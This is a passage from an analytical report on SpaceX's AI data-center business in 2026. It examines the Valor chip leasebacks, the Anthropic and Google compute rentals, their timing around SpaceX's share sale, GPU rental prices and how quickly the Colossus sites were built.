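By the end of April 2026 Valor had received $2.8 billion under the leases, including $1.9 billion in the first four months of the year. At that rate, about $480 million a month, the remaining $17.4 billion would take another three years to pay. Anthropic and Google could stop paying SpaceX much sooner. The prospectus does not make clear whether either tenant uses the leased machines, but SpaceX owes Valor the money either way.

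For accounting purposes, SpaceX still owns these chips. Roytburg explains that the xAI subsidiary sold them to Valor and leased them back. Companies often raise money this way, and the seller can remove the equipment from its books if the buyer takes control of it. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the xAI subsidiary had kept control and therefore treated the arrangement as a "failed sale leaseback", which is in effect a loan secured by the chips. SpaceX had to record a debt of about $9 billion to Valor.

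Because the leases count as loans, part of what SpaceX pays Valor is interest, which companies deduct only after calculating operating profit. The segment's third-quarter operating profit of $431 million is therefore after depreciation on Valor's chips but before the interest on the leases. SpaceX reports interest for the company as a whole, and it was $664 million in the first quarter. The AI segment may still have made a loss in the third quarter after interest, depending on how much of the company's interest belongs to it.

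Adding the $20.2 billion of lease payments to the $52.7 billion of capital expenditure would also be wrong. The chips are already on SpaceX's books, so the total would probably count much of the equipment twice.

Two specialists who spoke to Roytburg doubted that the terms were fair to SpaceX's other shareholders. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, noted that the prospectus describes some of SpaceX's dealings with Tesla as no less favorable than a deal with an outsider, but makes no such statement about Valor. He argued that if SpaceX is paying too much, the excess is a "disguised dividend" to Gracias. Nell Minow, who advises shareholders on corporate governance, called the leases "deeply troubling". Neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to Roytburg's request for comment. None of this proves that SpaceX overpaid, but if it did, it earns less from renting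 out the chips.

xAI may have had few cheaper choices at the time. Some of its other debt carried interest of 12.5%, which Roytburg describes as the sort of rate that lenders charge a company in distress. After the merger SpaceX repaid that debt with part of a $20 billion loan, on which the effective interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March. By borrowing more cheaply than xAI could, SpaceX has improved the economics of the data centers. It has not escaped the Valor leases, and xAI's subsidiary signed the third of them two months after the merger.

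### Is renting the better business?

Some analysts think the rentals are a better business than Grok. Morningstar's article argues that the Anthropic contract proved the data centers were valuable regardless of how xAI's models fared, and that it made money from idle capacity. The AI segment had done badly without such rentals. Excluding advertising on X, it provided only 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and it used $14 billion of cash. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* called renting to Anthropic "a masterful foundational move" even though Anthropic competes with Grok.

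The third-quarter results support this view, since the segment made an operating profit only after rentals had become its largest source of revenue. Other analysts had also become more optimistic after the second quarter. Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, found that the average forecast for the segment's 2026 revenue had risen by 25%, but the forecast for its capital expenditure had risen more, by 39%.

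The first argument against the rentals is that they depend on very few customers. In the second quarter a single customer, almost certainly Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $1.5 billion. That was nearly all of the $1.6 billion from cloud services. In the third quarter Anthropic's share rose to 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue and made up two-thirds of the AI segment's. Google has paid its full fee since October, which makes SpaceX somewhat less dependent on Anthropic, but Anthropic's rent is rising by more than Google's.

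Without Anthropic's $5 billion, and with almost the same costs, the AI segment would have had an operating loss of about $4.6 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole would have lost more than $2 billion instead of making its first operating profit as a listed company. The company might have found another tenant for some of the machines, but probably not for all of them at the same price.

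Critics also point to the mismatch between what SpaceX spends and what its customers have firmly agreed to pay. The Primer Desk, a website that analyzed the second-quarter accounts, contrasted $15.8 billion of AI spending with cloud contracts that customers can cancel on 90 days' notice. Bavto (2026) reported that SpaceX had $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the second quarter and added $6.7 billion in the first weeks of the third, for six months of service starting in October. The total of $20.8 billion is less than half of what SpaceX has spent on AI since the start of 2025.

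The $6.7 billion works out to about $1.1 billion a month, almost exactly the rate of the contract Johnsen confirmed in September. The two may be the same contract, although their reported start dates differ by two months. If they are, SpaceX had a firm commitment for only six months of an order that people were describing as worth billions of dollars a year.

This doesn't mean the other payments will stop. Anthropic has ordered more capacity several times since May, which would be unlikely if it planned to leave. But a lender or shareholder would normally want longer commitments before paying for tens of billions of dollars of equipment. SpaceX is relying on customers to stay because they need the machines.

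The analyst Craig Moffett raised a broader doubt in October, arguing that the AI investment boom ultimately requires businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX's main tenants are technology companies, which can keep paying high rents only if their own customers pay them. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-center owners worldwide need $8.5 trillion by 2030 but will see at most $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue, according to EconoTimes. An industry-wide shortfall would hurt SpaceX even if its own data centers were cheap and well run, because its tenants would need fewer machines and its competitors would be cutting prices.

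SpaceX has some protection because it can reduce future spending. It told investors in its prospectus that if its need for data centers grew more slowly than expected, it could spend less on AI and move the money to its other businesses. It also said its agreements with suppliers of parts and raw materials generally do not include binding long-term orders.

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in June 2026. Patra and Kapadia report that management was aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, and considered about 15 more realistic. Gerut cites forecasts that the company's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. Even if the machines that Anthropic rents today quickly earned back what they cost, the income would cover only a small part of this spending.

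## Were the deals made to help sell SpaceX shares?

The coming share sale gave SpaceX a good reason to sign up famous customers in May and June, and it probably affected the timing of both big rentals. Evidence since then suggests the rentals were still real business, especially the one to Anthropic.

### The grounds for suspicion

SpaceX filed confidentially for the share sale on 1 April. The Anthropic deal followed five weeks later, and the Google deal came a week before trading began. SpaceX's 3 June prospectus offered 555.6 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, which would raise $75 billion. The banks then used their option to buy more. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports final totals of 638.9 million shares and about $85.7 billion in proceeds. SpaceX itself sold all of these shares, so each extra dollar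 per share would have brought it more than $600 million.

Musk had even more to gain. He held about 4.77 billion shares, not counting options and shares he has yet to earn, so a 1% rise in the price made him about $6.4 billion richer. The prospectus also describes two share awards for Musk tied to SpaceX's market value, but these are a weaker motive because one also requires a Mars colony of at least a million people and the other also requires enormous data centers in space.

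A rental business could raise SpaceX's share price because investors often value a company at a multiple of its expected profit, and that multiple depends on the kind of business. In May, Roytburg reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon traded at roughly twice the multiple of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Investors who saw SpaceX as a cloud company rather than an aerospace company might pay about twice as much for the same expected profit. SpaceX lost $4.28 billion in the first quarter, so its valuation depended heavily on what investors thought it would become. Analysts told Roytburg that the Anthropic deal had "everything to do with an upcoming prospectus".

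Counterpoint Research similarly argued that the main purpose of Google's contract, for SpaceX, was to support the company's pitch to investors before the listing. The contract would have served that purpose, the firm said, by the time either side could end it.

Google also had close ties to SpaceX. It invested $900 million in the company in 2015, and Donald Harrison, Google's head of partnerships and corporate development, has sat on SpaceX's board since that year. The board judged Harrison independent, noting that in each of the previous three years, payments between SpaceX and his employer had not exceeded the greater of $200,000 or 5% of revenue. Under the new contract, a quarter's rent from Google at the full rate equals about 19% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

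There is little sign that the deals raised the share price. According to Roytburg, SpaceX was already aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion when it filed in April, a month before the Anthropic deal. The sale valued it at $1.78 trillion, near the bottom of that range. SpaceX also published the $135 price two days before it disclosed the Google contract, and did not raise it afterwards. But SpaceX may have chosen that price knowing that Google was about to sign. The deals may also have persuaded investors to pay a price they would otherwise have refused.

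### Did Musk want to hurt OpenAI?

Some observers suspected a more personal motive. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) argued that the Anthropic deal let Musk earn money from unused computing power before the listing and strike at his archrival, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, by helping OpenAI's main competitor.

Musk was still suing OpenAI when the Anthropic deal became public. A jury dismissed the case on 19 May, the day before SpaceX published its prospectus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026). OpenAI was then reportedly preparing to list its own shares, perhaps in September. Musk had lost in court by the time SpaceX disclosed the Google deal, but he could still hinder OpenAI by supplying its competitors.

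Musk may have wanted to hurt OpenAI, but this motive is hard to test because renting to Anthropic would have made sense for SpaceX even if he had no quarrel with OpenAI. If this had been the main aim, SpaceX might have offered Anthropic a discount. Instead, Anthropic appears to pay SpaceX significantly more than it pays for comparable long-term capacity. SpaceX also reportedly discussed renting to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Rivalry may help explain why Musk overcame his dislike of Anthropic so quickly, but it explains little about the deal's price or size.

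### What was a higher share price worth to Google?

SpaceX's prospectus does not give Google's stake. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) put it at 6.11% at the end of 2025, based on a filing in Alaska. SpaceX then issued many new shares in the merger with xAI and in the share sale, and issued others to Musk. Alphabet held 551.2 million shares on 30 June, according to Entrepreneur India's *Alphabet’s SpaceX Investment Grows Hits USD 94 Bn* (2026). That was about 4.2% of the total.

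Google will pay SpaceX about $30.4 billion if its contract runs to full term. If the chips were worthless to Google and it signed only to raise the value of its SpaceX shares, it would need SpaceX's value to rise by the rent divided by its stake to break even. That is about $500 billion with a 6.11% stake and about $725 billion with a 4.2% stake. The larger figure is equal to $55 a share, or 41% of the offer price.

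It would have made no sense for Google to pay the full rent for chips it did not need just to raise the value of its SpaceX stake. SpaceX and xAI were together worth $1.25 trillion at their February merger, and SpaceX was worth about $530 billion more at the offer price. Google's stake gained at most about $22 billion from that increase, and one contract could hardly have caused all of it.

Google has not committed to paying the full rent, though. It can leave at the start of April 2027, after six months at the full rate, which would cost $5.5 billion plus the reduced fees it paid before October. A rise of about $10 in SpaceX's share price, or 7% of the offer price, would cover the $5.5 billion. Google also got the use of the chips. If that was worth 80% of the rent, Google would overpay by only $1.1 billion over those six months, which a rise of $2 a share would cover.

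By this calculation, a large overpayment would not have made sense for Google, but a modest one is still possible. Google might also have signed a few weeks early as a favor to a company it partly owned, which would have cost it almost nothing.

Google also could not have turned a brief jump in SpaceX's share price around the listing into cash, because it was not yet free to sell its shares. In its second-quarter accounts, Alphabet (2026) valued those shares at $94.1 billion, all of them subject to limits on selling. Short-term limits covered $80.0 billion of the total, and restrictions on the other $14.1 billion run through the third quarter of 2027.

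However, Alphabet reported $99 billion of paper gains on its shareholdings for the quarter, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). These gains accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share.

### Is the same money going around in a circle?

Google's stakes in both companies have also led to a broader complaint about the AI industry. Critics call a deal circular when companies both invest in and buy from one another, because an investment can come back as revenue and make business look better than it is. Around the time of the listing, Gizmodo's *SpaceX’s Stratospheric IPO Launch Has a Couple of Heavy-Duty Stowaways* complained that the companies competing to control AI were also funding one another.

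SpaceX's rentals partly fit this description. Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, including $10 billion at its existing valuation, according to *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund* (2026). Anthropic pays rent to SpaceX, which Google partly owns. SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia, which held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares worth nearly $21 billion, according to an article on Webull.

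Very little of the money gets back to Google, though. For every dollar Anthropic pays SpaceX, Google's stake represents about 4 cents, before SpaceX's costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue from its own customers in May was also well over twice the rent it had agreed to pay, although it had many other bills. Counterpoint Research acknowledged the complaint about circular deals but considered the Google contract more tangible because Google was getting computing power it needed.

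The links do make all these companies more vulnerable to the same bad news. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic would need fewer chips and SpaceX would lose rent. Both of Google's stakes would probably lose value, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips. This is a serious risk for shareholders, but it doesn't mean the rent is fictitious.

### Sham revenue or good timing?

A sham sale exists mainly to improve the seller's accounts. The customer may have no use for what it buys, or may get its money back another way. A well-timed sale can also improve the accounts just before a listing, but the customer wants the product and pays for it.

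If SpaceX had made the deals only to help sell its shares, the rent would probably have been above the market price. Anthropic pays more than it would under a long contract, but customers usually pay extra for the right to leave early. The premium is suspicious only if other suppliers were offering similar short-term capacity for much less.

If the deals had been made to help sell SpaceX shares, the tenants would probably have owned some. Google did, but Anthropic has no reported stake. Anthropic will pay more than three times as much as Google once SpaceX has delivered all its capacity.

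Finally, if the deals had been made to help sell SpaceX shares, the contracts would probably have ended soon after the listing. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have given notice in August and left in November, but it enlarged its order instead. This roughly fits the forecast of Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, who told Roytburg in May that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years. Google has not yet had this choice, because it cannot leave its contract before April.

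SpaceX still had reasons to impress investors after June, because it wanted a high share price and its insiders were waiting for permission to sell. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic would spend billions of dollars more on capacity it did not need. Anthropic was preparing its own share sale, and unnecessary costs would have made its accounts look worse.

The two companies' accounts also match, at about $5 billion for the third quarter. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's rent was real revenue, even if the listing influenced when the deal was signed. There is less evidence on Google because its full payments began only in October, but its stake gave it little reason to rent chips it could not use.

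The headline totals were more misleading than the revenue because they would be correct only if both tenants stayed for the full term. But SpaceX had disclosed the exit clauses, so careful investors could have known before they bought shares that the tenants might leave early.

### What happened to the share price?

SpaceX shares rose 19% on their first day, according to *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026). But by early August they had fallen by roughly half from their June peak.

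| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offer price, June | $135 |
| End of first day, 12 June | About $161 |
| End of second day, 15 June | $192.50 |
| 30 June | $170.86 |
| After the August results | Below $135 |
| 13 August | $141.29 |
| About 28 October | $145.23 |
| 27 November | $127.44 |
| 4 December | About $132 |

SpaceX reported its first results as a listed company in August. Revenue had nearly doubled in a year to $7.8 billion, and the loss of $541 million was less than half what analysts had forecast. The shares still fell by as much as 11%. The Next Web attributed the fall to capital expenditure of $18.4 billion, most of it on AI, which was well above what investors had expected.

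Many insiders were also about to become free to sell. On 6 August, SpaceX lifted restrictions on more than 900 million shares, more than doubling the number available for trading, so it is hard to tell how much of the stock's weakness that week came from the results.

SpaceX reported in October that its AI segment's revenue had grown by more than 800% in a year and now made up over half of the company's total (Rogers, 2026, *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*). About a week later the shares were at $145.23, but by 27 November they had fallen to $127.44 (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*). Figures in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a price of about $132 on 4 December.

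Investors who bought at the offer price and kept their shares had therefore lost about 2% by then, even though rental income had grown much faster than the June contracts implied. If Google had kept all its shares, they would have been worth about $73 billion, down from $94 billion at the end of June.

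## Was computing power really scarce?

Anthropic was clearly short of computing power in the spring of 2026, and rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose steeply in the autumn. The market eased in late November, but one of those chips, the B200, still cost about 40% more to rent in early December than three months before.

### Rationing at Anthropic

Anthropic's peak-hour rule is better evidence of a shortage than its five-hour usage limits. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so Anthropic would have reason to cap heavy users even if it had chips to spare. But answering a question costs about the same at any hour, so discouraging use at peak times only helps if the chips are already fully used then.

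With the Colossus 1 deal, Anthropic dropped the peak-hour rule for Claude Code and raised the five-hour limits, but did not remove them. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the new capacity would directly help its individual subscribers. It also "considerably" raised the limits on its Opus models for software developers who use Claude through its API, which lets other programs use the model. API customers generally pay for what they use, so limiting their use can reduce revenue. Such limits also stop one customer from overloading the service, but Anthropic is unlikely to have raised them on the day of the deal if capacity was not a factor.

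Claude was also unreliable. Morningstar reported that Anthropic's main services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which works out to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. This is weaker evidence of scarcity, because software faults cause outages too. Alderson wrote in June that the peak-hour crunch had eased but that the service's stability still needed a lot of improvement.

Demand had grown very fast. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early May. Anthropic would have struggled to add computing power at that pace even if it had forecast the growth correctly.

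Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, 77% more than in the second, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors took from the amended prospectus. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity was equal to about half of that. Revenue rose by 47%, to $16.96 billion, so spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term capacity and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A company about to sell shares would normally have waited for cheaper capacity if it could.

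Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second, the first time on record that the increase had shrunk. If a lack of chips had been the only thing limiting the company's growth, growth should have sped up once it could use SpaceX's machines. Anthropic may have used some of them to train models or to give subscribers more for the same fee, neither of which brings in money immediately. Chips may also have stopped being its main constraint by the summer.

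### Why would Google rent from a rival?

Google is a more surprising customer because it designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and runs one of the world's largest networks of data centers. Moon reported that a Google spokesperson attributed the contract to unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise and called it "a short-term, timely agreement". Google had introduced the product only in October 2025, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

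The rental is small by Google's standards. SpaceX's numbers imply about 2 kilowatts per GPU for Colossus 2, and at that rate the 110,000 GPUs Google is renting need roughly 220 megawatts. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the data-center capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026 at roughly 13 gigawatts, so Google was adding less than 2% to its capacity. This fits the spokesperson's explanation better than the idea that Google was in serious trouble.

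Google is exposed to this kind of shortfall even though it designs its own chips, because TPUs need buildings and power just as GPUs do. Google also sells computing power to other companies, and it can't easily take back what it has promised them when one of its own products sells better than expected. Anthropic, for example, has a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, with the first capacity arriving in 2027.

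Google had little choice about the type of chip, because SpaceX's machines use Nvidia GPUs, but those GPUs may still have suited it. Google's cloud business rents Nvidia GPUs to customers whose software was written for them, so Google could run some of that work on SpaceX's machines and keep more of its own capacity for Gemini. This is a guess about how Google divides the work, but it would explain why a company with TPUs has a use for 110,000 GPUs.

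### What did the tenants pay per chip?

GPU rents are quoted per GPU-hour, the price of one GPU for one hour. At about 730 hours a month, Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs comes to about $5.27 per GPU-hour, and Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 comes to about $11.46.

Google probably pays more than twice as much because it gets newer chips. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to its successor, Blackwell. Alderson suspected that Google was getting GB200s, which combine Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, and that Anthropic had mostly H100s and H200s.

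The table compares the two contracts with market prices. The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The others come from Ornn, which tracks completed rentals, and were cited in SpaceX资讯's Chinese news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

| What is priced | Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
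|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original contract, average | June terms | $5.27 |
| Google's contract | June terms | $11.46 |
| H100, completed rentals | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| H100, advertised | Mid-October | $3.53 |
| H200, completed rentals | Late November | $6.53 |
| B200, completed rentals | Late November | $9.07 |
| B300, completed rentals | Late November | $10.87 |

Anthropic's average price can be explained as a mix of a lower rate at the older site, Colossus 1, and a higher rate at the newer one, Colossus 2. About 220,000 of its GPUs were at Colossus 1, which leaves roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2. If Anthropic paid $2.74 an hour for every chip at Colossus 1, the rest of its fee would come to about $10.57 an hour for each chip at Colossus 2, close to both Google's price and the market price of a Blackwell chip. The real split must be different, because Colossus 1 also has some newer chips.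 But SemiAnalysis, as reported by 钛媒体, also put SpaceX's price for large Blackwell customers such as Anthropic and Google at around $10 to $12 an hour.

These comparisons are all inexact, partly because the price measures are inconsistent. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, yet its price in the table is more than twice as high. The two prices are dated only about six weeks apart, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two measures are compiled. Even within the same week, sellers advertised H100s for 29% more than customers paid in completed rentals.

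The contracts also give Anthropic and Google CPUs, memory or storage, and the networking that lets tens of thousands of GPUs work on one job. Someone renting a single server needs much less of this. The contracts are written to last for years but allow an early exit, so neither a short-term nor a long-term price is quite the right comparison.

The date matters especially for Google. It agreed to its price in June, but a B200 still rented for only $6.38 an hour in early September, according to Ornn figures in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If Google's chips are comparable to B200s, it had agreed to pay about 80% more than that, or roughly $400 million a month extra. Some of that would pay for the additional equipment and the exit clause, and the difference would be smaller if the chips are closer to B300s. Still, this is the best evidence in the market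 data that Google overpaid. Rents rose most of the way to Google's price during the autumn, so the contract looked much more ordinary by the time Google was paying in full.

### Why couldn't suppliers keep up?

A GPU is useless until it is installed in a building with enough electricity, cooling and network connections, and a delay in any of these holds up the rest. Electricity often takes the longest, because a utility may need years to build new lines and substations before it can connect a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. Colossus avoids part of this delay by running mostly on its own gas turbines.

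Anthropic's other orders show that it was short of capacity it could use immediately. In the May announcement, it listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and the 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. Together these are more than 30 times the size of Colossus 1, but most of that capacity would arrive in 2027 or later, whereas SpaceX could hand over more than 300 megawatts within the month.

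Problems with permits and financing also cause delays. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing, and that without it capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". One supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find the money. The order from AMD also depends partly on agreeing on financing terms.

Borrowing may have become harder in the autumn. On 25 October Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk has an interest in saying this, since SpaceX has such income and competes with the neoclouds. But if he was right, some of the capacity that was supposed to end the shortage will arrive late or not at all.

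In August, SpaceX told analysts that demand for AI computing was growing by 200% a year and supply by only 20%, according to the Chinese-language summary in Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). These figures come from a seller and are hard to believe. If demand were tripling every year while supply barely grew, SpaceX would have had no reason to cut its prices three months later.

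### What happened to rents after the summer?

Rents rose at first. By Ornn's measure, the rent for a B200 rose from $6.38 an hour in early September to a peak of about $9.95 on 8 November, while the B300 peaked at around $14.30 in mid-October. SpaceX seems to have benefited from a strong market even earlier. On its August results call, SpaceX (2026) told investors it was getting "increasingly favorable economics" with each new agreement.

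Rents then fell, and by late November they were down from their peaks by 9% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the price of small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

Small customers had been paying more than Anthropic and Google for the same kind of chip. Some discount for large orders is normal, but 钛媒体 reported that the price cut brought the two prices roughly level, so the extra they had paid was mostly due to scarcity. SpaceX loses little directly, because its smaller tenants probably pay only a small part of its rent. The cut matters more as a warning about what large customers might demand when they can next leave.

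SpaceX's offer of the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up is a similar warning sign. SpaceX wanted about $5 per GPU-hour for delivery in early 2027, presumably because it expected H200 rents to keep falling. At that price, all 50,000 would bring in about $183 million a month, or about 6% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay in total.

Rents for some GPUs stopped falling. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rent rose 4.7% to $9.52 and rents for the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300's fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A few days later, 中财网 reported that three market trackers, including SemiAnalysis and Ornn, saw broadly stable rents. Ornn then put the B200 at $8.92.

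Part of the November fall may have come from regulation rather than weaker demand for AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the rental market, pointed to new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which may free those chips for others to rent. 中财网 likewise attributed a small, one-off drop in short-term rents to regulation.

In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers' accounts of AI startups that may have rented more servers than they needed. Companies tend to order too much when they fear they won't be able to get more later, so some of the demand during a shortage disappears once supply improves.

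### Could the shortage become a glut?

High rents encourage many companies to build data centers at once. These take a year or more to finish and may open at about the same time, when rents are no longer high enough to justify building them. Rents can fall a long way because GPUs are cheap to run, so an owner without a tenant will accept a much lower rent before switching them off.

SpaceX's own construction could help bring down the rents it is counting on, even if no other company built anything. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at its sites in early November and reported that it planned to reach about 13 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.4 in June 2026.

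Token prices are another concern. AI companies charge many customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents had moved in opposite directions during 2026. According to 中财网, rents were rising and token prices were falling, so a company that rents chips has to get more use out of each one to break even. Better software can make up for this by producing more tokens per chip. 中财网 also reported signs that growth in token use and AI spending was slowing, which would make the problem harder to overcome.

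Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $118 billion for its cloud customers, the same report found. The guarantees help those companies buy chips they might otherwise be unable to finance, so orders for Nvidia's chips are a less reliable sign of how much computing people want.

SpaceX said in August that demand would continue to exceed supply. It had some evidence besides its own forecasts, including the $6.7 billion of contracts it had just signed. Rents in early December still supported its case. 中财网 estimated that a cloud company could earn back the cost of a B200 in about nine months. If rents halved immediately, that would become about 18 months, still short compared with the several years a chip normally remains useful. But returns this high also attract new competitors.

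How long the shortage lasts may depend on which part of a data center is hardest to get. 中财网 described a worry that Nvidia and its suppliers will produce more chips than data centers have room for. Chip owners might then accept low rents, while buildings with working power connections remained scarce. That would hurt SpaceX as an owner of ageing GPUs, but it would benefit from any sites where it could install new ones sooner than its competitors.

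## Can SpaceX build data centers faster and more cheaply than others?

SpaceX's AI business has built data centers faster than most of its competitors, but its advertised construction times leave out much of the work. It gained some of that speed by running gas turbines without air permits, a practice now before a federal court. The evidence that SpaceX also builds more cheaply is weak.

### What do the 122 and 91 days measure?

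In its prospectus, SpaceX gives construction times for three clusters, or groups of GPUs that can work together on one job.

| Cluster | GPUs | Computing power | Time to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | About 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 91 days |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days |

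SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land, but xAI started with existing buildings. Colossus 1 occupies an old factory, and xAI began Colossus 2 in a warehouse that dates from 2023, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Both buildings already had walls and a roof, so xAI skipped a stage of construction that the benchmark includes.

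The 122 days also cover less than half of Colossus 1. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers, dates the first 100,000 GPUs to early September 2024. The site reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in mid-February 2025, between nine and ten months after the start of the 122 days.

SpaceX's advertised 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2 seems to leave out the early part of the project. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, dates xAI's purchase of the warehouse to 7 March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a timeline based largely on satellite images, shows turbines not yet fully connected on 8 September and a working site on 19 October. The first cluster therefore took at least six months from the purchase, about twice as long as advertised. SpaceX may have started counting when the first racks of chips were installed,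 since Musk posted a picture of some in July, roughly 91 days before Epoch AI's October date.

Six or seven months is still fast. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 by 22 August 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and wrote that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build that much capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after workers began clearing land. Epoch's estimate is better evidence of xAI's speed than the 91 days, because it covers most of a very large site and has a clear starting point.

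### How did xAI build so quickly?

Using existing buildings saved time, but electricity was the bigger obstacle. Cleanview reports that utilities told xAI its first cluster would wait years for power. It puts the wait in some eastern US markets at more than five years. Instead of waiting, xAI brought gas-fired generators to Memphis on trailers in the summer of 2024. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

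The turbines at Colossus 1 were mostly temporary. The site now appears to have 300 megawatts of grid power, and xAI has removed many of the turbines. Cleanview counted 12 in May 2026, with about 198 megawatts of capacity. Alderson's statement that Colossus runs largely on its own turbines was therefore out of date for Colossus 1, but true of the two sites together.

Colossus 2 had no grid power in May. Its electricity came across the state line from the grounds of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, where Cleanview counted 59 temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. xAI rented many of the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which already had a fleet of them, so xAI didn't have to wait for a manufacturer to build new ones. Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book in 2025.

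xAI added large Tesla batteries at both sites. When tens of thousands of GPUs start or pause a calculation together, their demand for power can change faster than a turbine can respond. Batteries cover the difference, and can keep machines running for a short time if a turbine fails.

xAI also had to add cooling as it added chips. The newest GPUs sit so close together that fans alone can't remove the heat, so liquid carries it to equipment outside. Epoch AI's images show xAI adding this equipment in stages. It had 121 chillers by September 2025, then added rows of large outdoor fans. By April, one row was working and another was half built. xAI could therefore start using one cluster while it built the cooling for the next.

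To get chips, xAI needed money and a supply from Nvidia. In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Nvidia had set aside GPUs for xAI, which still had to raise the money to buy them. The merger with SpaceX made raising money easier. In August 2026 Musk told investors that SpaceX would use only Nvidia chips for its new capacity and expected to get a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's output in 2027.

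Musk also explained that SpaceX plans to have far more power and cooling than its chips need because GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them. A GPU left idle for lack of electricity therefore wastes more money than a turbine left idle for lack of GPUs. If the 110,000 GPUs in Google's contract stood idle for one month, SpaceX would lose $920 million in rent.

When asked how rockets had helped, Musk compared SpaceX building data centers to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team. This boast is hard to test. Experience with difficult hardware may well help SpaceX run several jobs at once, but another company with enough money could use every method described above.

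SpaceX also pays higher wages to build faster. In October it offered employees a 20% premium for six-week assignments at the Memphis and Southaven sites, according to an internal email described in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

### How much has SpaceX installed?

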